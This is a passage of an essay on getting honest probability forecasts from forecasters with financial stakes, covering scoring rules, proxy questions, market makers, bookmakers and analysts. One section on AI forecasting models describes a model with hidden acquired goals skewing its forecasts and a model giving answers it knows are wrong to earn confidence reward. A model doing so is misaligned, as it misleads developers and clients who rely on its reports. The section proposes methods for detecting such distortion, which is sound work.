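A client could also offer a prize so large that the stake hardly matters. Suppose the client pays the square-root shareholder in lottery tickets, and the shareholder believes the probability is 0.7. Its report depends on the prize as follows:

| Prize | Report |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.64 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 |
| $1 million | 0.69 |
| $100 million | 0.70 |

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) present procedures that use very large payments. Both assume that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how much any amount of money can matter to the forecaster. As the payments grow, the elicited probabilities approach the forecaster's true beliefs.

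The obvious weakness is cost, since the $1 million prize in the table would cost the client about $790,000 on average. Tsakas notes that the original papers acknowledge this difficulty and that the alternative is hypothetical payments. The method also depends on the assumption about utility. The forecaster for whom every $20,000 halves the value of a dollar has no limit on how bad a loss can be, and it would report 0.54 however large the prize. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) proved in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no finite budget can rule out manipulation if the forecaster cares about what the client will do with the forecast.

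Jaffray and Karni's other procedure first infers the forecaster's existing stake from its choices and then elicits the belief by standard methods. Tsakas objects that this takes a lot of data and covers only monetary stakes. The procedure also can't work for the forecaster in the halving example, whose choices are the same whether it has a hidden stake or a different belief.

Armantier and Treich suggest considering not paying forecasters for accuracy. In their experiment, hypothetical payments produced noisier but less biased reports. A client who asks many forecasters can average out some of the noise, but hypothetical payments give the forecasters no financial reason to investigate.

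### Asking about something else

Tsakas proposes asking about a second variable, called a proxy, instead of the original event. The forecaster must have no stake in the proxy once the original event's outcome is known.

Suppose a client wants to know an analyst's belief about the merger but can't see the analyst's portfolio. The client can make its own proxy, using a procedure that Tsakas describes with coloured balls:

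1. The client asks a group of antitrust lawyers whether the merger will close. It puts a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no.
2. It adds some meaningless balls, half of them green and half red.
3. It draws a ball, which happens to be green. It tells the analyst the colour, and also that 40% of the green balls came from lawyers.
4. It asks the analyst two questions. If the merger closes, what is the probability that this ball came from a lawyer? And what is it if the merger fails?
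5. Once the outcome is known, it scores only the answer that applies, using a proper scoring rule and lottery tickets.

The analyst's shares will be worth $50 each if the merger closes, whether or not the ball came from a lawyer. So within each question, its stake and the value of the prize are both fixed. The prize may be worth more to the analyst if the merger fails, but that doesn't change its best answer to either question. The analyst also can't hedge its answers unless somebody will take bets on the client's urn.

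Suppose the analyst answers 0.475 if the merger closes and 0.10 if it fails. (The first number is higher because the analyst thinks the lawyers know something, so a lawyer's yes is more likely when the merger is going to close.) Write x for the probability it gives the merger after seeing the green ball. Its two answers have to average out to the 40% that the client announced:

0.475x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.40, so x = 0.80.

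The green ball has raised this belief above the one the client wants. To undo that, we can calculate what the analyst would believe if it learned that the ball was meaningless. The analyst gives a probability of 0.80 × 0.525 = 0.42 to both the merger closing and the ball being meaningless, and 0.60 to the ball being meaningless, so it would then believe the merger had a 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 chance of closing. A meaningless ball carries no information about the merger, so 0.70 is also what the analyst believed before it saw the ball.

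In Tsakas's version with the paralysed man, the proxy is a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the real drug. His wife puts the probability that he received it at 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. By the same steps, she gives him a 10% chance of recovery without the drug, whereas her insurance choice, taken at face value, suggested 90%.

The method relies on four assumptions:

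- The forecaster has no stake in the proxy once it knows the outcome. An analyst who owned part of the lawyers' firm might have one.
- Some result of the proxy, such as a meaningless ball, leaves the forecaster's original belief unchanged.
- The forecaster accepts the probability that the client announces for the proxy.
- The proxy is related to the event, so the answers to the two questions differ.

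The client can check only the last of these from the forecaster's answers. It has to take the others on trust, but it can look for a proxy that makes them plausible. Tsakas compares this to the search for an instrumental variable in statistics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable they care about with a more believable one about a variable they choose. The method also avoids Karni and Safra's result this way, because the client has good reason to think the analyst has no further stake in the urn, even though it still knows nothing about the analyst's stake in the merger.

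In practice, small errors in the answers can cause large errors in the calculated belief. If the analyst rounds 0.475 up to 0.50, the calculation gives a belief of 0.625 instead of 0.70. Rounding down to 0.45 gives 0.79. Tsakas acknowledges that people often update their beliefs badly and have trouble with hypothetical questions, so errors of this size seem likely.

An earlier paper, Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows only how to find out whether a report is too high or too low. The client needs an action that makes the event a little more likely, such as donating to the campaign of a candidate whose victory the forecaster is predicting. The forecaster first makes a report, which is scored in lottery tickets, and then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both a prize and the donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only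 the prize and tails only the donation. The chances of the prize and of the donation are the same in both tosses. The forecaster prefers the first only if the prize is worth more to it when the candidate wins, in which case its report is too high. If it prefers the second, its report is too low. This method takes just one extra question, but the client has to be able to influence the event, which few clients could do if the forecast were about a merger.

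### Insuring before the information arrives

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy in which forecasters who start from a commonly known probability must play an insurance game with one another before they receive any private information. Afterwards, the client scores their forecasts in lottery tickets. If they played the game in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could have done better by changing only their own strategy, they will treat the tickets as risk-neutral forecasters with no stake would.

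A simplified version with an ordinary market and a very small fee shows why this works. A forecaster's reported odds are its believed odds multiplied by the relative value to it of a dollar in the two outcomes. If it is risk-averse and can trade freely, it trades until this product equals the market's odds. If it then receives private information and can no longer trade, its believed odds and reported odds change by the same factor, so the client sees the market's odds updated with the forecaster's information.

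Suppose the market price is 0.5, and the shareholder with 1,000 shares starts with a belief of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. It bets about $5,400 on the merger, at which point a dollar is worth two-thirds as much to it if the merger closes as if it fails. A lawyer then tells it something that it was three times as likely to hear if the merger was going to close. Its odds rise to 4.5, a belief of 0.82, but it reports two-thirds of those odds, which is 3, or a probability of 0.75. Someone who started at 0.5 and heard the same news would also believe 0.75.

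The result is very different if the shareholder can trade at other times:

| When the shareholder can trade | Report after the news |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.78 |
| Only before the news | 0.75 |
| Before and after, with the price still at 0.5 | 0.50 |

The 0.78 depends on how many shares the forecaster owns, so a client can't interpret it without knowing that number. The 0.50 is the market price and includes no information from the lawyer. The client can learn how informative the lawyer's news was only from the 0.75, which can be used without knowing about the shares.

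The client doesn't learn that the shareholder's own belief is 0.82. Hanson argues that people usually want forecasts for the information in them, and 0.75 is enough for that. The harder problem is that everybody has to insure before learning anything relevant, and then stop trading. That might be feasible for a panel that receives confidential documents on a fixed date, but a professional analyst picks up information all the time and can usually trade on it.

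### When forecasters predict the results of their own choices

Sometimes the event depends on a choice the forecaster makes. For example, a client might ask a broker how likely the portfolio the broker picked is to reach some target. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay for the choice or the forecast no longer separates the two incentives, because the choice affects the event being forecast.

Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, illustrate this with a multiple-choice question followed by a question about confidence. Suppose a right answer earns $5, and the quadratic rule pays up to $20 for the stated probability that the answer is right. A student who picks the best answer and honestly gives it a 40% chance of being right expects $2 for the answer and $15.20 for the forecast, or $17.20 in total. A student who instead picks an obviously wrong answer and gives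 it a 0% chance earns $20 from the forecast. Paying for only one of the two at random halves both expected totals, so the wrong answer still pays better.

A different payment rule solves the problem for this question. The student states a probability, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is higher than the stated probability, the student wins $20 with a chance equal to the number. Otherwise, the student wins $20 if the answer was right. The student still does best by stating the probability honestly, but the expected payment is now $11.60 for the answer with a 40% chance of being right and $10 for the obviously wrong one.

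Pęski and Stewart worked out which questions allow a payment like this. An experimenter can always ask what payoff people expect from their choice, or how much they would pay to exchange it for the one that turns out to be best. In many problems, however, asking for the probability that the choice was the best one, or that a test score is above some cutoff, gives people a reason to choose differently. By the same reasoning, a client whose broker earns a share of the returns may do better to ask what return the broker expects than how likely the return is to reach a target.

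A payment designed to reward honest reports can still fail if people want something besides money. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, studied one such design, which asks people to compare a bet on themselves with a lottery. Their subjects reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs, because they liked having more control over whether they won.

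### An AI with a known reward and unknown goals

These methods were designed mainly for human forecasters, so applying them to an AI is an inference. A developer knows how it rewards a forecasting model in training, but it may not know what goals the model has acquired. Suppose the model has come to want the merger to close. This doesn't distort its forecasts if it can't influence the merger and values each unit of reward equally in both outcomes. Its forecasts are distorted if it values reward more in one outcome, as it might if it wants resources for a project that can only go ahead if the merger closes.

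Lottery tickets and random payment deal only with the reward that the developer controls. If a model earns reward from both forecasting and trading, the developer could reward only one of them, chosen at random, in each round of training. The model would then have no reason to use its forecasts to insure its trades. This wouldn't remove a goal that the developer doesn't know about. Very large rewards look easier to give to an AI than to a person, since the developer only has to write down a bigger number. But the increase has to matter to the model, and a training method that rescales all rewards to a standard size would cancel it.

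Pęski and Stewart's results could be useful when a model must state its confidence in its own answers. A developer that scores confidence separately may be rewarding the model for giving answers it knows are wrong, and the developer can check for this using only the reward it designed. Hanson's game would be harder to adapt. The developer could easily withhold documents from the model until it has taken out insurance, but the insurance would have to compensate the model with something it values, and each additional unit would have to be worth less to the model than the last.

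The proxy method seems the most promising, because the developer doesn't need to know what the model wants from the merger. The developer can show the model a prediction that has a 40% chance of being real, ask the two questions and solve for the belief. The model still has to care about the reward, believe the 40% figure and not care whether the prediction was real once it knows the outcome. A model that suspects a test might not believe the figure. The developer could check the method by training two copies of a model, giving only one a stake in some set of events, and seeing whether the method recovers the same beliefs from both.

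## Can someone with no interest in the outcome still quote accurate odds?

Market makers are the best evidence that someone indifferent to an outcome can still quote accurate odds. A market maker continually quotes a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and it earns the gap between them. It may not care whether a merger closes, but anyone can trade at its quotes, so better-informed traders will take its money if those quotes are wrong.

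### How a market maker learns from its customers

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how a market maker sets quotes when some customers know more than it does. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the merger closes and nothing if it fails, and the market maker initially puts the probability of closing at 0.5. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one contract. A fifth of them know whether the merger will close. The rest trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker can't tell the two kinds apart.

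If the merger is going to close, all of the informed customers will buy and so will half of the others, so the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the merger is going to fail, that probability is only 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a purchase therefore raises the probability of the merger to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60.

The market maker can do this calculation before anyone arrives, so it sets its selling price (the ask) at 0.60. The same reasoning gives a buying price (the bid) of 0.40. At these prices it breaks even on average. There is a 10% chance that the next customer knows the merger will close, in which case the market maker loses 40 cents. There is a 40% chance that the next customer is an uninformed buyer, who pays 10 cents more than the contract is worth on average. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 4 cents. If the market maker asked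 for more than 0.60, a competitor could undercut it and still make a profit.

After one purchase, the market maker's belief is 0.60, and its bid and ask rise to 0.50 and 0.69. If a share α of customers are informed, each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 1.5 here, and each sale divides them by the same number. A sale would now return the belief to 0.50, while a second purchase would instead raise it to 0.69.

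A market maker that ignored the first purchase and still asked for 0.60 would lose an average of 9 cents on the next contract it sold, because that contract would be worth 0.69 on average. It couldn't recover the loss by buying contracts, because anyone who wanted to sell would go to a competitor bidding 0.50 rather than accept its bid of 0.40.

The speed of learning depends heavily on how many customers are informed. The last column below gives the average number of trades before the market maker's belief passes 0.95, if the merger is in fact going to close:

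| Share of customers who are informed | First bid and ask | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.40 and 0.60 | 40 |
| 10% | 0.45 and 0.55 | 150 |
| 5% | 0.475 and 0.525 | 600 |
| 0% | 0.50 and 0.50 | never gets there |

With no informed customers, the market maker multiplies the odds by 1 after every trade, so it keeps quoting 0.50 however many people buy, and loses nothing by doing so. Some lawyers may be certain that the merger will close, but unless they trade, the market maker has no way to find out and no reason to try. Its accuracy comes entirely from customers who hold positions in the event.

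Too many informed customers can also stop trade. If uninformed customers buy less as the price rises, a wide gap between the quotes drives them away, and the market maker has nobody left to recover its losses from. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, the market maker cannot break even at any selling price once 30% of customers are informed. It stops selling, so informed customers can no longer reveal what they know by buying.

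The market maker in this model isn't hedged. For example, after selling eight more contracts than it has bought, it must pay $8 if the merger closes. It still quotes accurately because it is risk-neutral, just as a risk-neutral forecaster with a stake still reports its belief under a proper scoring rule. A risk-averse market maker would move its quotes to keep such positions from building up, so hedging them could bring its quotes closer to its belief.

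Real customers also choose how much to trade. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled one informed trader who knows what a share will be worth, alongside "noise traders" who buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the combined order, and they move the price in proportion to it:

change in price = (σ_v / 2σ_u) × net number of shares bought,

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's value, given what the market makers know, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If σ_v is $4 and σ_u is 1,000 shares, a net purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by $2. An informed trader who knows that the share is worth $4 more than its current price will buy 1,000 shares, which on average moves the price halfway to the true value. Buying more would push up the price it has to pay. When there are many rounds of trading, the rest of its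 information reaches the price by the end.

Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, need not make its price less accurate, because the informed trader profits from their losses. If their orders double, each share traded moves the price half as much, but the informed trader doubles its own order, so the price ends up just as accurate. Kyle notes that this result would not hold if the informed trader were risk-averse.

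### A bookmaker with a balanced book

A bookmaker's indifference to the outcome can leave it with no reason to be accurate. Suppose bettors stake $100 on a match, $80 of it on one team. The bookmaker keeps $5 and sets odds that pay the remaining $95 to the bettors who backed the winner. Each dollar on the popular team then returns about $1.19 if that team wins, and each dollar on the other team returns $4.75 if it wins. The book is balanced because the bookmaker makes $5 either way.

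Excluding the commission, these odds imply that the popular team has an 80% chance of winning. They would still imply 80% if its true chance were 60%. Its supporters would then lose 29 cents per dollar on average and their opponents would gain 90 cents, but the bookmaker would still make $5. Bettors who noticed the error could stake more on the other team until the odds became accurate. Whether this happens depends on what the bettors know and how much money they have, and the bookmaker doesn't need to check whether the odds are accurate.

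Bookmakers are widely believed to do this. Levitt tested the belief with data on American football in *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), later published as *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004). Football bookmakers usually set a points spread, a handicap meant to make the two sides of a bet about equally likely to win. If the spread is 3 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 3. A bettor risks $110 to win $100, so has to win 52.4% of the time to break even.

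The data came from a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 season, in which 285 people paid $250 each to enter and picked five games a week. Levitt had 19,770 picks on 242 games. If the spreads were balancing the bets, the picks in each game should have split roughly evenly. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Only a fifth of games had a split of 55 to 45 or closer, compared with the nearly two-thirds expected if each pick had been a coin toss.

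The imbalance was also predictable. When the visiting team was the favourite, it attracted 68% of the picks, and those picks won only 47.8% of the time. Picks on home underdogs won 57.7% of the time. One season is a small sample, but visiting favourites also beat the spread in only 46.7% of games between 1980 and 2001. Levitt argues that bookmakers know bettors like favourites, so they set spreads that make favourites a slightly bad bet. He estimated that this raised their gross profit from 5% to 6.16% of the amount bet, an increase of 23%. Bookmakers can lose money on any one game, but by his calculation, one following this strategy would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

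These bookmakers had a stake in nearly every game and relied on forecasting better than their customers, but their spreads weren't quite honest forecasts. A bookmaker can profitably shade its odds as long as the error is too small for informed bettors to exploit. The 10% commission makes small errors unprofitable to bet on, but this error was slightly too large, so betting against every visiting favourite over those two decades would have made a small profit.

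Later studies challenged Levitt's evidence more than his conclusion that the books were unbalanced. Paul and Weinbach (2008) objected that a contest with a fixed entry fee could produce very different results from those of a real bookmaker, whose many customers bet different amounts. In *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, they had used the percentage of dollars bet on each side in the 2006 football season, and again found much more money on favourites, especially visiting ones. *Sportsbook Behavior in the NCAA Football Betting Market* (2009) found unbalanced betting in college football, as did *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* in basketball.

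A bookmaker that posts its honest forecast will still attract lopsided bets if its customers are biased, so an unbalanced book doesn't by itself show that the bookmaker is shading its odds. The evidence for shading is that the popular side wins less than half the time. Whether or not it shades its odds, a bookmaker with an unbalanced book can lose money if its forecast is wrong. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* found that every operation it examined took substantial financial risks even though cheap hedges were available.

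### If everyone copies the price

A forecaster who can trade freely often does best by reporting the market price, regardless of its own beliefs. One forecaster doing this causes little harm, since the market price is often a good forecast. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explain why it can't work if every forecaster does it.

In their model, traders can pay a cost, c, to learn something about an asset's future return. Those who don't pay can still learn from the price, because informed traders push it up when the news is good. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, there would be no stable outcome. Each informed trader could stop paying and do just as well by looking at the price, but if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing and someone would gain by paying again.

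What makes a stable outcome possible is noise, meaning changes in the price that have nothing to do with information. The uninformed traders then can't tell exactly why the price has moved, so the informed traders keep some of their advantage. People buy information until doing so is no better than relying on the price. At that point, the share of the informed traders' information that the price reflects (the squared correlation between the two) is

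1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a is the traders' risk aversion and n is the amount of uncertainty the information resolves relative to the amount it leaves. If the information resolves half of the uncertainty, n is 1. With ac = 0.05, the price reflects 89% of the information. If the information costs four times as much, the price reflects 51%.

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes the price less accurate at first, but it also makes information more valuable, so enough extra people buy information to restore the price's accuracy. The number of informed traders shrinks towards zero as the noise does.

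Suppose all the investors in a merger hedge their shares fully and use the market price as their forecast. Calling the antitrust lawyer, which was worth $62.50 to an advisor paid for accuracy, is worth nothing to any of them. Each forecast is exactly as good as the price, but nobody is adding information to the price. By contrast, a forecaster that reports the price but bets on its own belief can move the price towards what it knows.

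### Do prices survive traders with other motives?

Some people trade to move a price. Politicians have often bet on themselves in the hope of looking more likely to win, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* In theory, other traders should profit by reversing a manipulator's trades. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on events in a currency that they could then convert only into charitable donations. Choosing at random, they raised the price by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered it by 5 points in others and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets closed slowly:

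| Time since the trades | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. However, these were small markets, with 27 traders on average. To save money, the researchers had left out any market that would cost more than about $2 to move. Nobody could expect to earn more than that by reversing one of the researchers' trades, so it isn't surprising that many people didn't bother.

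Prices recovered faster where there was more competition. In the week after the trades, prices reversed 33% of the change in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the others. They reversed 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent forecast, compared with 23% in the rest, though this difference was only weakly significant. A follow-up on 110 markets that paid out in dollars again found that other traders reversed only part of the change. The follow-up's trades were also small, averaging about $16.

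Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market in which traders hold different beliefs and somebody pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.55. If the traders keep their own beliefs, they reverse about 40% of the change. If they adopt the market price as their belief, they reverse none of it, so a market in which everyone copies the price can't correct an error.

Earlier experiments had suggested that manipulation fails quickly. Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. But races are short and frequent, so bettors may have largely agreed on the right odds.

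Larger markets attract more people who can correct a price, but also manipulators with more money. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on the site Polymarket and temporarily pushed up his odds. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated traders like this one in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and found that a rich trader with a mistaken belief moves the price in proportion to the trader's share of the market's money. The distortion lasts longer when others follow the price or learn slowly.

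Market prices can also be inaccurate without a manipulator. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked whether they would achieve their own goals, such as going to the gym three times in a week. The goals were met 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with an equivalent error of 0.9 points in markets about outside events. Most of the traders were strangers who had no obvious stake in the goal and lost money if they were wrong, but they knew little about the person. The person cared most about the outcome and could control it, but also had information the strangers lacked, and their trades supplied 38% of the eventual movement towards the right answer.

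### Who pays for a wrong quote?

The market maker and the balanced bookmaker can be equally indifferent to an event, but only the market maker loses money when its quote is wrong. Suppose both put the probability at 0.80 when it is really 0.60. If the market maker buys contracts at 80 cents, it loses an average of 20 cents on each one, while the bookmaker still makes its $5.

A hedge can put a market maker in the bookmaker's position. If a market maker resells every contract at 80 cents as soon as it buys one, someone else bears any loss, and the market maker has no reason to check whether 0.80 is right. If it hedges only some of its risks, as option dealers do when they offset moves in the share price, it still loses money when it misjudges the others.

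A client can therefore learn more by asking an indifferent advisor whether it would trade at its forecast than by asking whether it cares about the outcome. An advisor that forecasts 0.80, and will buy contracts at 0.78 or sell them at 0.82 and hold the resulting position, loses money if it is badly wrong. But the offer has to be open to people who might know better, such as the antitrust lawyers. If only the client can accept it, and the client knows nothing about the merger, the advisor is like a market maker with no informed customers and can keep quoting 0.80 even if that is wrong.

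## When does a hedged position profit from volatility?

An option dealer that hedges against moves in a share's price usually still cares a great deal about how far the price moves, even though it no longer cares whether the price rises or falls.

### Calls, puts and straddles

A call is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date, and a put is the right to sell one on the same terms. If the strike is $40 and the share trades at $50 on that date, the call is worth $10 and the put is worth nothing. If the share trades at $30, the put is worth $10 and the call is worth nothing.

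Someone who buys a call and a put with the same strike and date owns a straddle. On that date the straddle is worth the distance between the share price and the strike, in whichever direction. The advisor with options in the merger story owned straddles at $40, and had paid $8 for each:

| Share price on the final date | Value of the straddle | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $2 |
| $35 | $5 | −$3 |
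| $40 | $0 | −$8 |
| $44 | $4 | −$4 |
| $50 | $10 | $2 |

A trader who knows that a company is about to face a lawsuit, but not who will win it, might buy a straddle. *Derivatives and market illiquidity* contrasts this familiar case with a model in which traders know something about the result itself and sell options. They are less uncertain about the final price than the people they trade with, so they expect a smaller surprise than the options are priced for. By this reasoning, a well-informed forecaster who trades options may profit from low volatility.

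### Hedging an option against small moves

Before its final date, an option's value rises and falls with the share price. Its delta is the change in its value when the share rises by $1. Suppose a trader owns a call with a delta of 0.5 and shorts half a share against it. If the share rises by 10 cents, the call gains 5 cents and the short position loses 5 cents. The trader is hedged against small moves in either direction.

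The hedge works less well for larger moves because the delta changes as the share price moves. Gamma is the change in delta when the share rises by $1. With a gamma of 0.05, the call's delta will be 0.55 after a $1 rise and 0.45 after a $1 fall. If the share rises by x dollars, the delta rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.05x, and its average over the move is 0.5 + 0.025x. The call gains that average times x, or 0.5x + 0.025x². The short position loses 0.5x, which leaves a profit of 0.025x².

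If the share falls by x dollars instead, the call loses 0.5x − 0.025x² and the short position gains 0.5x. The profit is again 0.025x², or half of gamma times the squared move.

The trader pays for this through time decay. An option loses a little value every day that nothing happens, because less time remains for a large move. Putting the two together,

daily profit ≈ ½ × gamma × (price move)² − time decay.

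With a gamma of 0.05 and a decay of 10 cents a day, the results for the option's buyer and seller are:

| Move in the share price, up or down | Hedged buyer | Hedged seller |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$0.10 | $0.10 |
| $1 | −$0.075 | $0.075 |
| $2 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | $0.125 | −$0.125 |
| $4 | $0.30 | −$0.30 |

Both traders are indifferent between a rise and a fall of the same size, but they have opposite preferences about volatility. If daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, each breaks even on average. The buyer loses money on about two days in three and makes it back on the days with large moves.

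The formula is an approximation because it treats gamma as constant during the day and leaves out the rise in option prices when traders start to expect larger moves. A buyer can profit from that rise before the share moves.

### What the position might do to a forecast

Suppose first that the advisor can't influence the share price and its client pays it under a proper scoring rule to forecast whether the coming week will be turbulent. The options then give the advisor an ordinary stake in that event. Like the shareholder with a stake in the merger, the advisor understates the chance of turbulence if it is risk-averse, and reports its actual belief if it values every dollar equally.

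The incentive is very different if investors act on the advisor's forecasts. The target's shares are worth $20 more if the merger closes than if it fails, so if investors fully adopt the advisor's forecast, raising it by 0.2 lifts the price by $4. An advisor that believes the probability is 0.7 all week, and reports 0.7, leaves the price unchanged and loses 10 cents a day on each option. If it instead alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 each day, it moves the price by $4 every day and earns 30 cents. On hedged options for 100,000 shares, the advisor loses $10,000 a day with the steady forecast and makes $30,000 a day with the alternating one, regardless of whether the merger eventually closes.

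The advisor could also exaggerate the chance of something extreme, such as a regulator suing to break up both companies. If clients believe the warning, they will pay more for options and the advisor can sell at a profit, even if nothing extreme happens. Or it could be honest about the probability but choose when to announce it. News that comes out the day after the options expire doesn't help their owner, so the owner would want to publish early, and to publish several findings together if they point the same way. Three moves of $1 on separate days earn 7.5 cents before time decay, while one move of $3 earns 22.5 cents.

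An advisor that has sold options has the opposite incentives. It gains by playing down extreme risks, revising its forecasts in small steps, and holding back bad news until the options have expired. Clients may find this advisor's steadiness reassuring.

These are inferences from the payoffs, and no one has documented this behaviour among forecasters who own options. There is better evidence that hedging trades change how much prices move, and that analysts respond when their employers earn money from trading.

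### How hedging changes volatility

A trader who owns the call in the example has to keep adjusting the hedge. After a $1 rise, the delta is 0.55, so the trader shorts another 0.05 of a share. After a fall, the trader buys some back. Option buyers who hedge therefore sell after rises and buy after falls, which dampens price moves. Option sellers who hedge do the reverse, which amplifies them.

*Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets* (2025) works through the feedback for dealers who have sold calls. Suppose news alone would raise a share's price by $1, and each dollar of increase leads the dealers to buy enough shares to add another 20 cents. Those 20 cents lead to more buying, and the total rise is 1/(1 − 0.2), or $1.25. If the dealers had bought the options instead, the same news would raise the price by 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 cents.

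Ni, Pearson and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* that market makers' hedging affects both the volatility of share returns and the chance of large moves. In an early draft of the paper, Pearson, Poteshman and White (2006) estimated the size of the effect using daily records of option positions from 1990 to 2001 for shares with options on the Chicago Board Options Exchange. They calculated the combined gamma of the traders most likely to hedge, and found that shares moved less when those traders had bought options on balance and more when they had sold them.

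The average share in the draft moved 3.1% a day. A one-standard-deviation change in the hedgers' gamma was associated with a change of 0.37 percentage points in that daily move, or about 12% of the average. Hedging can push volatility up or down, so this doesn't mean that it causes 12% of every move. The pattern held for large and small companies, and after Pearson and colleagues allowed for traders who might buy options because they already expected volatility.

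This mechanical effect works against the hedger's own interests. A trader who bought options and wants volatility reduces it by hedging, while a seller who wants small price moves makes large ones larger. A forecaster hoping to profit from volatility would have to create it another way, for example through what it publishes.

### Analysts whose employers earn commissions

Many analysts work for brokerages, which earn a commission each time a client buys or sells. The commission is the same whether the share price then rises or falls. Like an option owner, who gains when the price moves, the brokerage gains when its forecasts lead clients to trade, and it needn't care which way the price goes.

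In practice, the incentive to generate trades gives analysts a reason to be optimistic. Suppose a brokerage has 100 clients and 20 of them own a certain share. All 100 can act on a favourable forecast by buying, but only the 20 owners can easily act on an unfavourable one. The others would have to borrow shares and sell them short, which costs money and which many funds avoid. *The impact of trading commission incentives on analysts' stock coverage decisions* (Hayes, 1998) was an early treatment of this incentive.

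Beyer and Guttman later modelled an analyst whose pay rises with trading volume and falls with the squared error of the forecast. The analyst exaggerates both good and bad news, and exaggerates more when each trade pays more. Good news leads to more trading, so upward exaggeration is more common and the average forecast is too optimistic. Investors in the model understand these biases and still trade, because an exaggerated forecast contains information.

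In *Do Analysts' Reports Generate Trade for Their Firms?*, Irvine used Toronto Stock Exchange records that identify the brokerage behind each trade, and found that brokerages had a larger share of trading in the companies their analysts covered. Irvine's 2004 follow-up, using data from 1993 and 1994, found that "buy" recommendations brought in extra trades but optimistic earnings forecasts did not. In 2005, Jackson studied ten years of Australian data and also found more trading for analysts with favourable recommendations, but no clear benefit from optimistic earnings forecasts. Analysts who had ranked highly in a survey the year before attracted more trading too, so a good reputation was also worth money.

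Later American data do show a reward for optimistic earnings forecasts. They cover about 179,000 occasions from 2011 to 2015 when an analyst at one of 18 large brokerages issued a forecast. On average, the analyst's brokerage handled 5.3% of trading in the company's shares around that date. The table shows how much the brokerage's share of trading rose, relative to that average, when an analyst moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile on each measure. The commission figures assume 3 cents per share traded.

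| Measure | Rise in the brokerage's share of trading | Extra commissions per analyst per year |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of the forecast | 1.0% | $19,260 |
| Accuracy of the forecast | 1.3% | $27,002 |
| Accuracy in the previous year | 2.1% | $42,674 |

Accuracy brought in more trading than optimism did. Even so, analysts whose optimism had brought in a lot of trading one year tended to be more optimistic the next, while those whose accuracy had brought in trading did not become more accurate. This is probably because raising a forecast is easier than making it more accurate. Analysts whose research generated little trading were also more likely to move to a smaller brokerage the following year.

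None of this proves that a particular analyst was dishonest, since a sincerely optimistic analyst would also attract more buyers. The change from one year to the next is harder to explain by sincere optimism. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2004) also attributed some excessive optimism to potential revenue, especially from trading, but found that part of it came from analysts choosing to cover companies with better prospects and from ordinary errors of judgement.

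Reputation seems to discourage analysts from distorting forecasts that clients can soon check. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, found that concern for reputation kept analysts honest about short-term earnings but not about long-term growth. A company reports its earnings within months, but an analyst may have left the job before a five-year growth forecast can be checked. If the same holds for other forecasters, warnings about rare disasters should be especially easy to distort, because a client may wait decades to find out whether a 2% risk was really 1%.

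### A test for manufactured movement

A client can check for some of this without knowing the forecaster's positions or anything about the subject of the forecast. The check works because an honest forecaster's belief today must equal the average of its possible beliefs tomorrow. If it expected to revise its forecast upward or downward, it would already have done so.

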